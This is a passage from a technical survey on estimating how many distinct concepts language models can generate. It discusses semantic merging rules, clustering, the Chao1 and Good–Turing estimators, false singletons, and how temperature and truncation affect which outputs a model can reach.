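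A program can also look up each output in an external register and merge names that lead to the same entry, as KnowSum does with theorems. This takes only one lookup per output but requires an existing register. The method cannot match outputs that are missing from the register, so it is almost useless for product ideas. Its results also depend on which concepts the register's editors gave their own entries.

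Two statements *entail* each other if a reader could infer each from the other. Kuhn and colleagues test this with a classifier, a small language model trained to label one text as entailing another, contradicting it or neither. They run the classifier on each pair of answers in both directions and merge the two only if the classifier finds entailment both times. They attach the question to each answer because "Paris" alone is not a statement. Checking every pair among 1,000 outputs takes 999,000 classifier runs.

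Entailment classifiers often separate answers that differ only in length. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested 1,000 pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The pairs scored an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An *embedding* is a vector that a neural network computes from a text, and texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. This rule merges two outputs if the distance between their vectors is below a threshold. The method is fast because the network processes each output only once. When Hoche and colleagues timed comparisons of 20 answers, entailment took over a second and embeddings took about 0.03 seconds. At those speeds, checking all pairs among 10,000 outputs for entailment would take about three and a half days, while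 computing their embeddings would take about 15 seconds.

Comparing embeddings tends to merge statements that share a subject but disagree. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in a correct answer, the two versions had an average similarity of 0.91. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarity of 0.94 for the two sentences about Shannon. A threshold high enough to separate such pairs would also separate many paraphrases.

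Hoche and colleagues trained an embedding network that reads the question along with the answer. In its training data, all correct answers to a question count as equivalent. This is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?", but it would merge the thousands of correct answers to "Name a theorem" into one concept.

The most flexible rule is to ask a language model whether two outputs are the same. Each comparison needs at least one call to a model that is usually larger than an entailment classifier. The result depends heavily on the instructions. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) asks the model whether the second response would give a reader substantially new or different information. *VISTA* (2026) asks whether each output entails the other, but tells the model to ignore differences in "wording or detail level". An exact date and a bare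 year could easily count as different under the first prompt and the same under the second. The model can also give a different answer when it is shown the same pair again.

### Five hard pairs

The next table shows the verdicts each rule should give if it works as intended. The last column uses the definition in *NoveltyBench*, under which two outputs differ if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other.

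| Pair | Identical strings | Shared register entry | Entailment in both directions | Benefit from seeing the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pythagorean theorem" and "theorem of Pythagoras" | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| The Pythagorean theorem and the law of cosines, which generalises it | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Diabetes and type 2 diabetes | Different | Different, if both have entries | Different | Depends on the request |
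| A folding laundry basket and one that doubles as a stool | Different | No entries | Different | Depends on the request |
| "Euler's theorem" in number theory and "Euler's theorem" in geometry | Same | Different, if the text shows which is meant | Different, if the text states them | Different |

The last pair shows that even the strictest rule can merge different concepts. If the researcher saved only the name, without the surrounding text, no later rule can separate the two theorems.

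Under mutual entailment, two outputs express the same concept if each implies the other. A classifier should find that the law of cosines entails the Pythagorean theorem, which is its special case for right triangles, but not the reverse, so the two stay separate. In strict logic, however, all theorems that follow from the same axioms are equivalent given those axioms, so the rule would merge them all into one concept. The rule still works because classifiers learn from people's judgements about what one sentence implies about another, which are much narrower than logical consequence.

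"Type 2 diabetes" entails "diabetes", but not the reverse. A test that requires entailment in both directions therefore treats them as different concepts, and a model that sometimes answers "diabetes" and sometimes "type 2 diabetes" gets two entries in the catalogue. Comparing embeddings would probably merge the two, but it might also merge type 1 with type 2.

### From matching pairs to groups

A catalogue of concepts requires groups of outputs that do not overlap. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) gives three conditions for this. Every output must match itself, a match must hold in both directions, and matching must be transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Matching only identical strings meets all three conditions.

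The *NoveltyBench* definition can fail the second condition. Someone who has seen the plain laundry basket may well benefit from seeing the one that doubles as a stool, but someone who sees them in the reverse order gains little from the plain one.

Similarity is not transitive, so two outputs can each match a third without matching each other. Suppose three outputs are represented by vectors in a plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. Neighbouring vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.87, but the outer two have only 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, the middle output matches both of the others, but they do not match each other. The same happens if a judge matches a laundry basket with a basket that doubles as a stool, and matches that basket with an ordinary folding stool, but does not match the laundry basket with the folding stool.

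Researchers deal with such chains in different ways. *Single linkage* puts an output in a group if it matches any member, and *complete linkage* requires it to match every member. *Greedy clustering* takes the outputs one at a time, compares each with one representative of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Suppose five ideas, A to E, each match only their neighbours in the alphabet:

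| Method | Resulting groups | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | ABCDE | 1 |
| Greedy, in the order B, D, A, C, E | ABC, DE | 2 |
| Greedy, in the order A, B, C, D, E | AB, CD, E | 3 |
| Complete linkage | AB, CD, E (or another split into three) | 3 |

All four rows use the same verdicts on the same pairs. With greedy clustering, even the order in which the model produced the ideas can change the count.

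Published methods differ in how they form groups from pairwise comparisons, often without much discussion. *VISTA* links every pair that passes the entailment test and treats each connected set as a group, which is single linkage. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) and *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) compare each answer with the first member of each group, while Zhang and colleagues compare it with a random member. Both Farquhar's team and Kuhn's justify using one representative on the grounds that sameness of meaning is transitive, which is true of an ideal equivalence relation but need not be true of a classifier's results.

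With this shortcut, if 1,000 outputs form 200 groups, each output needs at most 200 comparisons, for a total below 200,000 instead of 499,500. Wright and colleagues had 70 million claims from 27 models and needed to reduce the number of comparisons further. They used embeddings to find the most similar earlier claims and ran the entailment test only on those. A new claim joined the group of its best match, which could be any member of that group. Chains can grow under this rule, and the team used a second clustering method to break up any group of more than 100 claims.

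Single linkage is especially vulnerable to false matches, because one wrong link joins two whole groups. If a rule wrongly matched one in a thousand of the pairs that express different concepts, the invented sample of 1,000 draws would contain nearly 500 false links. If these links were spread at random, they would join most of the 200 concepts into a single group. Real errors mostly occur between similar concepts, so they would do less damage, but the damage would grow with the sample size.

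Liu proposes *spectral clustering*, which looks for sets of outputs with many links inside and few links outside, so that isolated errors matter less. The method is better suited to measuring entropy than to finding rare concepts. It requires the number of groups, which is the length of the catalogue, either in advance or from a separate estimate. Liu's error bound also becomes much weaker when some groups are far smaller than the average. In the invented sample, 80 of the 200 groups contain a single output and so have no internal links.

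### Whether there is a correct grain

The *grain* of a catalogue is how finely it divides concepts. One view is that concepts have real boundaries, which a merging rule can get right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets and sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The names differ by one letter but refer to different mutations, so a rule that merged them would be mistaken. If instead any grain were as good as any other, a researcher could get almost any total by choosing a suitable rule, and the total would be little evidence about the model.

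The opposing view is that the purpose of the catalogue determines how finely to divide outputs into concepts. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service started. Some answers gave "1 October 1998" and others only "1998". Their method treated these as different meanings, which made the model look uncertain. They note that the difference probably didn't matter here but would in other contexts. In *NoveltyBench*, two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. That makes sense for someone who wants a new story, but someone collecting character names would count them separately.

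In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) group an agent's actions by meaning and face the same choice of how many categories to use. They warn that too few categories hide important differences and too many make the results hard to interpret. They leave that choice to expert judgement or to the method that discovers the categories.

The case for letting a count's purpose decide how finely to divide concepts is stronger for ideas and stories, because nobody has fixed their boundaries. Specialists have agreed on many of the boundaries between theorems and between diseases, so most purposes lead to similar lists. But a medical register can list both a disease and its subtypes, and the number of diseases a model can name then depends on which level is counted. Some outputs should stay separate for any reasonable purpose, such as a claim and its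 negation.

When it is uncertain whether outputs express the same concept, a researcher can group them twice, once finely and once coarsely. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) asks several variants of a model how likely two answers are to be the same. The finer grouping puts two answers together if the lowest of these probabilities meets a threshold of one half, and the coarser grouping does so if the highest meets it. A large gap between the two concept counts would show that many pairs are borderline.

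### Agreement with human judges

Several teams have compared automatic rules with human labels:

| Rule | Outputs compared | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier (Kuhn and colleagues) | Short answers from two question sets, 300 labelled in all | 92.7% and 95.5% |
| Entailment classifier (McCabe and colleagues) | Short answers to questions with several correct answers | 85% of pairs |
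| Language model testing entailment (McCabe and colleagues) | The same answers | 84% of pairs |
| Embeddings, strictest to loosest threshold (McCabe and colleagues) | The same answers | 82% to 66% of pairs |
| Classifier trained on human labels (Zhang and colleagues) | Responses to open-ended requests, 100 pairs | 79% |

Agreement is highest for short factual answers and lowest for open-ended ones, where sameness is harder to define. McCabe and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini answers that one person had sorted by meaning, so their figures partly depend on how finely that person distinguished meanings. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs themselves, trained the classifier on 1,000 and tested it on the other 100, which gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points. An appendix reports an accuracy of 71%, but this is incompatible with the reported F1 score of 0.811 on 100 pairs,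 whereas 79% is compatible. The standard word-overlap measures they tried did considerably worse than the classifier.

People disagree about whether outputs express the same concept, which limits how much any of these figures can mean. In the study by Wright and colleagues, two annotators decided whether a claim left out of a group should have been in it, and agreed on 87% of 360 examples. They also rated how coherent the groups were on a five-point scale, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.44. A third annotator helped resolve the disagreements.

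Wright and colleagues then used a language model, checked against these labels, to compare their entailment method with embeddings alone. Groups formed by entailment scored 4.17 out of 5 for cohesion, compared with 3.48 for embeddings. But with entailment, 13.8% of the ungrouped claims that the model checked belonged in a group, compared with 0.4% with embeddings. The entailment method therefore made more cohesive groups but many more false singletons. The cohesion score is also lenient, because a group could get full marks if its claims shared one piece of information. For example, claims about diabetes and type 2 diabetes could get full marks without being equivalent.

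*Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs that a small entailment classifier had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. It did not check for pairs that the classifier should have merged but didn't.

Many papers judge merging rules by whether they help to detect wrong answers, which is a poor guide to how well the rules count concepts. Hoche and colleagues' trained embeddings raised the average detection score to 0.76, from 0.68 for the strongest existing method, where guessing would score 0.5. In *Anchor and Check*, replacing normalised string matching with entailment lowered detection scores by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points on two question sets, even though string matching counts every paraphrase as a different answer.

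A rule can also agree with a perfect judge on most pairs and still miscount the concepts. In the invented sample, if the 52 common concepts share their draws evenly, fewer than 1% of all pairs express the same concept. A rule that never merged anything would agree with the judge on more than 99% of pairs, but it would list 1,000 concepts instead of 200. A better check for estimating unseen concepts is to pick singletons at random and have a person search the rest of the catalogue for another wording of each.

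## How the merging rule changes counts and estimated totals

Changing the merging rule usually changes the estimated total far more than it changes the length of the catalogue. Counting the invented sample's 1,000 draws by exact wording instead of by broad topic makes the catalogue about six times as long, but it makes the Chao1 total nineteen times as high. The estimators rely on how many concepts were seen once or twice, and merging decisions change those counts most.

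### One sample under three rules

The middle row below is the invented sample used so far. The other two rows, also invented, show the same 1,000 draws under a stricter and a looser merging rule.

| Draws count as the same if they share | Catalogue | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Missing mass | Estimated unseen | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact string | 520 | 400 | 60 | 40% | 1,333 | 1,853 |
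| A meaning | 200 | 80 | 30 | 8% | 107 | 307 |
| A topic | 90 | 12 | 10 | 1.2% | 7 | 97 |

All three rows can be correct. About 40% of further draws would have a new wording, 8% would express a new concept and 1.2% would concern a new topic. Presenting 1,853 as a number of concepts would be a mistake, because it is an estimated minimum for the number of wordings.

Chao1 estimates the number of unseen concepts as $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ and adds it to the catalogue. From the bottom row to the top, $f_1$ rises 33-fold and $f_2$ sixfold, so the estimated number unseen rises by a factor of about 185. Of the 400 string singletons, 80 belong to concepts that appeared once, and the other 320 are rare wordings of concepts that appeared repeatedly. For example, if a model mentions a concept 14 times, ten times in one wording and once in each of four others, the concept adds four singletons under the strict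 rule and none under the middle one.

The effect of a single decision depends on which group it changes:

| Change to the middle row | Catalogue | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 80 | 30 | 306.7 |
| One mention of a common concept gets its own entry | 201 | 81 | 30 | 310.4 |
| A doubleton splits into two singletons | 201 | 82 | 29 | 316.9 |
| A concept seen three times splits into a doubleton and a singleton | 201 | 81 | 31 | 306.8 |
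| Two singletons merge | 199 | 78 | 31 | 297.1 |
| A doubleton merges into a common concept | 199 | 80 | 29 | 309.3 |

Each decision changes the catalogue by one entry, but the estimated total can change by ten or hardly at all. In the last row, a merge raises the total because it removes a doubleton from the denominator. A stricter rule that only splits existing groups can never lower the estimated missing mass, $f_1/n$, because a draw that is already alone in its group stays alone.

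### The same outputs counted differently

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* reports a contrast of this kind with real outputs. It counts prompt fragments, which are short instructions meant to improve a model's performance, such as one to leave out filler words. According to an appendix, the program adds every candidate to the pool before checking which ones help, so the totals probably include useless instructions.

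For each of five benchmarks, a model proposed 180 fragments in three runs of sixty, and the researchers merged fragments by word overlap. When they required an overlap of at least 0.5, nearly every fragment stayed separate and $f_1/n$ stayed near 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 gave estimated totals from about 191 for HoVer, which tests claim checking, to about 550 for IFBench, which tests instruction following. If all 180 fragments counted as different, the bias-corrected Chao1 formula would give 16,290, its maximum for 180 draws.

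Neither threshold is clearly right. "Answer without any filler words" and "Leave out filler words in the answer" (both invented here) mean the same thing, but their overlap is 0.33, so only the looser threshold of 0.25 merges them. That threshold also merges the first instruction with "Answer in exactly ten words", which has a different meaning but overlaps with it by exactly 0.25. The paper treats its curves as upper bounds because word overlap misses paraphrases. This reasoning is sound for the strict threshold, but at 0.25 wrong merges could push the curve below the true count. The paper also concludes that whether the count levels off depends on the granularity and not on the task. At a fixed threshold the tasks still differ almost threefold, although totals from three runs are too uncertain to conclude much from that difference.

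The choice of clustering method can matter as much as a threshold. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a claim that the answers of many language models to "Write a metaphor involving time" form just two clusters. They applied several methods to the same 2,150 answers from 43 models:

| Method | Groups found |
|---|---|
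| Spectral method, which looks for weakly connected parts of a similarity network | 4 |
| Density method, which looks for crowded regions among the embeddings | 5 |
| Mixture model fitted to the embeddings, in two versions | 42 and 44 |
| Language model naming what each answer compares time to | 144 |

One model answered with brainstormed lists, and removing its 50 answers lowers the last figure from 144 to 78. The methods do not all count the same thing, since a crowded region of embeddings need not correspond to one idea, but anyone who treated the "number of groups" as the number of metaphors could report 4 or 144. The common answers are much less uncertain. By the language model's labels, 90.2% of the answers compare time to a river.

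The rule for extracting concepts has a similar effect, even before any merging. In a separate set of 750 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, the answers compared time to 37 different things, according to the labels. But 132 answers listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 things appeared only in those answers. A researcher who kept only answers with a single metaphor would count 11.

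Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how often an embedding model gives different ideas similar embeddings. Among pairs of answers to the same prompt that a language model had labelled as different ideas, 20% had a cosine similarity above 0.8. The figure was 32% among pairs that a clustering program had put in different groups. If all 1,000 draws expressed different ideas, and each new draw had an independent 20% chance of wrongly matching any given idea already listed, greedy clustering would list only about 25 ideas. Real errors are concentrated among similar ideas, so the undercount would be smaller, but a threshold of 0.8 is clearly too loose for counting metaphors with that embedding model.

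Meincke and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.8 to identify repeated product ideas, but with a different embedding model. The average similarity within their pools of GPT-4 ideas was between about 0.26 and 0.43, depending on the prompt. In the data of Schaeffer and colleagues, pairs of metaphors by the same model on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.805. A score of 0.8 is therefore unusually high in the first study but about average in the second. Meincke and colleagues warn that another embedding model could give dramatically different results, so a threshold taken from another paper means little unless the embedding model and the task are the same.

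Their estimate of about 3,700 ideas is very sensitive to this choice. Their formula infers the total from the share of repeats, which was 13.8%. The table shows what it would give for a session of 1,200 ideas if a different threshold had halved or doubled that share:

| Share of repeats | Different ideas in the session | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 1,117 | 8,290 |
| 13.8% | 1,034 | 3,940 |
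| 27.6% | 869 | 1,750 |

Halving the share of repeats adds 8% to the number of different ideas and more than doubles the estimated total.

Some estimated totals are less sensitive to the merging rule. In the repeated knowledge crawls about ancient Babylon, matching entities by meaning instead of by exact name lowered the two-run estimate by only about 15%. Two-run estimates depend on the overlap between runs, not on the square of the number of singletons.

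### Why more sampling does not remove the errors

Suppose a merging rule fails to recognise 2% of draws, chosen at random, and gives each its own entry. If the true missing mass is $M$, the estimate $f_1/n$ will be about $0.02 + 0.98M$. For the invented sample that is 9.8% instead of 8%, a small error. But as sampling continues and $M$ approaches zero, the estimate levels off at 2%, so a researcher who planned to stop when it fell below 1% would never reach that threshold.

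The estimate is still literally correct, because 2% of further draws would receive new entries, but those entries would be new wordings of known concepts. Good–Turing describes the sampler together with its merging rule, so it cannot separate variety in the model's output from the rule's mistakes.

Chao1 gets worse as the sample grows. Take a sampler with 300 concepts, all of which appear in 10,000 draws, five of them exactly twice and the rest more often. A correct catalogue has no singletons, so Chao1 gives 300. Now add 200 false singletons, 2% of the draws. The catalogue has 500 entries and the estimate is

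$$500 + \frac{200^2}{2 \times 5} = 4{,}500.$$

The bias-corrected formula gives about 3,800, which is hardly better. After another 10,000 draws, making 20,000 in total, there would be about 400 false singletons. If there were still five doubletons, the estimate would be 16,700, which is much further from the truth.

Chao1 is therefore no longer a minimum when the sample contains false singletons. Statisticians who estimate populations from repeated sightings call an excess of units seen once *one-inflation*. Böhning, Kaskasamkul and van der Heijden modified the estimator in *A modification of Chao's lower bound estimator in the case of one-inflation* because the usual version can be far too high when one-inflation is present. One-inflation can also make confidence intervals unreliable. *Two-step semiparametric empirical likelihood inference from capture-recapture data with missing covariates*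 (2025) used simulations to compare a model that ignored one-inflation with one that allowed for it. In the worst reported case, a lower limit that should have been below the true total in 95% of samples was below it in only 8% with the first model, compared with 94% with the second.

Similar errors can affect estimates of entropy. McCabe and colleagues took the grouping of answers as given when they tested their hybrid estimator, and they acknowledge that the entropy estimate could be too high if the grouping often misses matches.

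Wrong merges have the opposite effect. Imagine a sampler with 10,000 equally likely concepts, spread evenly over 100 topics, and a rule that merges everything within a topic. After 1,000 draws, the results would be roughly as follows:

| | Correct rule | Rule that merges whole topics |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 952 | 100 |
| $f_1$ | 905 | 0 |
| Missing mass | 90% | 0 |
| Chao1 total | 10,000 | 100 |

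The sample contains less than a tenth of the concepts, but under the loose rule it looks complete. Further sampling cannot raise the total above 100, because the rule produces only 100 groups.

This error is harder to notice than false singletons. When a catalogue is full of false singletons, $f_1$ keeps rising and a reader would recognise many entries as repeats. The frequency counts from the loose rule look exactly like those of a sampler that really has 100 concepts, so a reader can detect the error only by reading the outputs inside the groups.

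### Sequencing errors and false species

Microbiologists have dealt with false singletons for years. They identify the microbes in a sample of water or soil by reading many short pieces of DNA and sorting them into groups that stand for species. If the machine misreads a few letters, a known microbe can look like a new one. Most such errors occur only once, so they add singletons.

Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, proposed discarding the observed number of singletons and estimating it from the other counts. The inequality behind Chao1, applied one step up, gives a minimum for the number of singletons from $f_2$ and $f_3$, namely $2f_2^2/(3f_3)$ in large samples. Chiu and Chao then use Good–Turing estimates to correct for the amount by which this minimum falls short. After simplification, the result is

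$$\hat f_1 = \frac{4f_2^2}{3f_3} - \frac{f_2 f_3}{2f_4}.$$

The estimate of the true number of singletons was tested on simulated communities of 2,000 species, in which each sampled individual had a 10% chance of becoming a false new species. It was usually close, but it was too low when the sample was small and the species were very unequal in abundance. A singleton count that keeps rising as the sample grows is a warning sign of errors. In the simulations, the count always rose when there were errors but eventually fell when there were none.

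Chiu and Chao then applied the formula to virus DNA from pig faeces and from reclaimed water:

| | Pig faeces | Reclaimed water |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 9,988 | 9,973 |
| Observed singletons | 8,025 | 7,986 |
| Estimated true singletons | 2,831 | 2,105 |
| Chao1 from the original counts | 62,057 | 70,299 |
| Chao1 after the correction | 10,261 | 7,134 |

The correction lowers both totals by more than 80% and reverses their order. Nobody knows the true numbers, and Chiu and Chao warn against ranking whole communities by lower bounds. Two earlier methods that also try to allow for errors gave 1,990 and 846,113 for the pig sample, so the choice of correction is a large source of uncertainty.

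The formula does not carry over well to catalogues of model output. For the invented sample, where $f_2 = 30$, $f_3 = 16$ and $f_4 = 10$, it estimates 51 true singletons instead of the observed 80. This would lower the Chao1 total from 307 to about 214. But if the three counts are independent Poisson variables, the estimate's standard error is about 35, so the difference from 80 is no evidence of false singletons. With scarcer data, the formula can give a negative number. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data*, a study of insect diversity, adapts the formula for this reason.

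A larger sample would reduce the noise, but the formula could still count real rare concepts as errors. The power law that roughly fits the invented sample, with an exponent of 0.4, implies fixed ratios between the frequency counts. With those ratios, the formula gives only 52% of the true number of singletons, however large the sample. The warning sign is ambiguous for the same reason. The Zipf sampler described earlier has 10,000 concepts and no merging errors, yet its singleton count rises from about 410 in 1,000 draws to about 1,840 in 10,000.

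Unlike misread DNA, paraphrases also recur. If a model names a theorem 100 times and uses an unusual name for it 2% of the time, the unusual name will appear about twice and become a false doubleton. Other names will appear three or four times. Chiu and Chao's correction requires $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ to be reliable, and it detects errors only when they inflate $f_1$ out of proportion to the other counts. If rare wordings have a smooth tail of frequencies, they inflate all the counts together, and the correction may detect little error. When doubletons are doubtful too, Chiu and Chao suggest estimating $f_2$ from higher counts, but this adds random error and still requires those higher counts to be reliable.

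Deleting all singletons is no solution, because Chao1 adds nothing to the observed count when $f_1 = 0$. In the invented sample, the catalogue and the estimated total would both be 120. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, point out that common programs for cleaning up DNA data delete singletons by default and that many researchers then calculate Chao1 from what is left. A researcher who drops every concept a model mentioned only once, in case it is noise, gets the same meaningless result.

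Deng and colleagues consider Chao1 highly questionable even when the singletons are kept, because so many of them are errors. They suggest grouping sequences more coarsely, at 97% similarity, so that small misreadings no longer create new species. The equivalent for model outputs is a looser merging rule, which has the risks already described. They also suggest measures that give rare species less weight. These are less sensitive to false singletons, but in the pig sample the correction still cut the Hill number of order 2 from 27,801 to 6,404.

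Comparisons between samples can still be valid if an error affects every sample equally, but merging errors may not do so when the samples come from different language models. Under the same rule, a model that varies its phrasing more will produce more false singletons, so it could appear to have more concepts than a model that always uses the standard name.

### Reporting a range of thresholds

The usual 95% interval for Chao1 in the invented sample is about 260 to 391. This interval is calculated for a single merging rule, and both the string total of 1,853 and the topic total of 97 lie far outside it. A paper that reports only this interval omits the uncertainty from the choice of merging rule, which may be the largest source of uncertainty.

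A better report repeats the whole calculation at several thresholds and gives the catalogue, $f_1$, $f_2$, the missing mass and the estimated total for each. Readers can then see whether a change in the total comes from many new singletons or from the loss of a few doubletons. The researcher should choose the thresholds before looking at the totals. Pairs labelled by a human judge can help set the limits. The strictest threshold should make almost no wrong merges, and the loosest should miss almost no correct ones. The strings and topics in the invented example are too extreme to serve as limits, because neither gives a reasonable count of concepts.

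If the estimated total is nearly constant across the thresholds that the judge considers reasonable, the merging rule probably matters little. If it changes fivefold, the result should be reported as a range of estimates. A claim that one model has more concepts than another should hold at every reasonable threshold, with the same rule applied to both models. KnowSum reports the share of the estimated total already seen. A stable share across thresholds is limited reassurance, because the catalogue and the total can both change a great deal while the share stays about the same.

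The report should also describe the merging procedure in enough detail for someone to repeat it, including the embedding model or judge's instructions, how pairs become groups and how singletons are treated. In microbiology, *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* asks researchers to name their clean-up program because DADA2 removes singletons and Deblur keeps them, but Deng and colleagues describe removal as the default in both. Readers can't be expected to guess what an unpublished merging script did when specialists disagree about what a standard program does.

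### Checking singletons by hand

A threshold sweep shows how much the merging rule affects the results, but someone has to read the entries to judge which threshold is closest to the truth. In a catalogue of 200 concepts with 80 singletons, one person can check every singleton against the full list. In a larger catalogue, that person can check 100 randomly chosen singletons against the entries most similar to each, preferably found by a different method from the one used to build the catalogue. If 25 of the 100 are rewordings of other entries, the estimated share of false singletons is 25%, give or take about eight percentage points.

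The auditor should record what each false singleton matches, because the corrected total depends on it. Suppose 20 of the invented sample's 80 singletons are false:

| What the 20 false singletons match | Corrected catalogue | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts seen three or more times | 180 | 60 | 30 | 240 |
| Each other, in ten pairs | 190 | 60 | 40 | 235 |
| Twenty different doubletons | 180 | 60 | 10 | 360 |

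The missing mass falls from 8% to 6% in every row. The estimated total falls in the first two rows but rises in the third, because each doubleton that gains a draw is no longer counted in $f_2$. Multiplying the original estimate by 75% would therefore be wrong. The doubletons need checking as well, since each one strongly affects the total.

An auditor who checks only singletons can't find wrong merges, which hide singletons inside larger groups. The auditor can look for them by picking random draws from groups with two or more members and checking whether any other draw in the same group expresses the same concept. In the invented sample, 920 draws are in such groups. If 2% of them expressed concepts that appeared nowhere else, and all came from common groups, there would be 18 hidden singletons. Restoring them would raise the missing mass from 8% to 9.8% and the Chao1 total from 307 to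 378. The auditor would have to read several hundred draws to find such errors, since a random 100 would contain only about two.

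## Prompts, decoding settings and the outputs they make reachable

Every estimate of unseen concepts applies only to the prompt and decoding settings used to draw the sample, because changing either can change the total number of concepts the model can produce. Lowering the temperature makes rare concepts rarer. *Truncation*, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, can make them impossible to produce, and no estimator can then recover them from the sample.

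### Temperature and truncation in a small example

The usual form of truncation is *top-p sampling*. At each step, it keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Software conventionally applies the temperature before top-p, as Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*.

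Suppose a model's next token determines which of six concepts its answer will express:

| Concept | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.7$ | $T = 1$, top-p 0.9 | $T = 0.7$, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 62.3% | 52.6% | 66.6% |
| B | 25% | 23.1% | 26.3% | 24.7% |
| C | 12% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 8.7% |
| D | 8% | 4.5% | 8.4% | 0 |
| E | 4% | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |

Without truncation, concept F appears on average about ten times in 1,000 draws at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.7$, it appears about 2.3 times on average and has a 10% chance of not appearing at all. A larger sample would compensate for this lower frequency.

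With top-p at 0.9, no sample, however large, can include every concept. At $T = 1$, concepts A to D have 95% of the probability, so E and F are impossible. At $T = 0.7$, A to C have 93.5%, so D becomes impossible too. Lowering the temperature does not by itself make any concept impossible, but it can push one below the top-p cut-off. Raising the temperature can bring a concept back. At $T = 1.5$, A to D would have just under 90%, so E would be reachable again.

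In 1,000 draws at $T = 0.7$ with top-p 0.9, concept C would appear about 87 times. With no singletons, the estimated missing mass is zero and Chao1 gives a total of three. Both figures are correct for this sampler. A better estimator would not recover the concepts that truncation removed, because the sample contains no information about them. If the 6.5% of probability below the cut-off were divided among a million concepts instead of three, the truncated sampler would still produce A, B and C with the same probabilities.

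Discarding tokens removes a concept only if every wording of it requires a discarded token. A model that can't start its answer with "Pythagorean" may still be able to write "the theorem of Pythagoras". Even two available tokens at each of 100 steps allow about $10^{30}$ texts, so a count of reachable concepts still needs a minimum probability for including a concept.

### How much truncation removes

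In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often truncation would exclude words that people wrote. They gave five open models passages from fiction, news and Wikipedia, and checked whether truncation would keep each next token. Top-p excluded 8.0% of the tokens at 0.9 and 3.9% at 0.95. Keeping only the ten most likely tokens excluded 18.1%. In a separate analysis of GPT-2, an unusually large share of the excluded tokens belonged to content words, which are the words most likely to distinguish one concept from another.

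These rates do not give the share of concepts that are unreachable. If exclusions were independent, a rate of 8% would leave only about 19% of 20-token passages reachable word for word. Exclusions may cluster, which would leave more passages reachable. A concept also needs only one reachable wording.

Aboulalaâ recommends sampling at $T = 1$ without truncation to study everything a model can produce, but some of the output will be nonsense. If implausible tokens together have a 3% probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. Raising the temperature makes this worse. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) analysed how much of a target distribution a model covers as the temperature rises. Coverage commonly increases at first, then peaks and falls below its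 value at $T = 1$, because unacceptable tokens take up more and more of the probability. In a catalogue of concepts, the resulting nonsense would mostly appear as singletons (concepts seen only once), which would raise the estimates of how many concepts remain unseen.

Researchers can't always choose these settings. Aboulalaâ reports that several leading models now reject any sampling settings except the defaults, and that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't disclose the settings in their chat products. Software can also apply truncation that the researcher didn't request. Garcés Arias and colleagues note that the defaults in their text-generation library could exclude more tokens than their chosen setting would. Estimates from such systems are valid for the systems as they run, but a researcher can't tell whether a missing concept is improbable or impossible.

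### What sixteen models write about without a topic

Kwon and Zou prompted 16 open models with 36 topic-neutral openings, six in each of six styles. The styles included conversational phrases, reasoning phrases such as "Let's break this down.", the first words of an article, and bare punctuation. Each model produced 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens at $T = 1$ with top-p 0.9, for a total of 256,000. About 6.8% of the texts ended up repeating a phrase, and the researchers cut these off where the repetition began. They then used GPT-OSS-120B to label each text with a category and a subcategory, and excluded 9,682 texts for which labeling failed or returned "unknown".

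The four model families wrote about noticeably different things:

| Family | Models | Mathematics and programming | Religion | Other common content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | 51.7% | under 0.05% | |
| Qwen | 7 | 22.7% | 2.6% | Multiple-choice exam questions |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 19.9% | 4.6% | |
| Llama | 5 | Lowest of the four | 1.9% | Literature 9.1%, psychology 7.6%, philosophy 6.7% |

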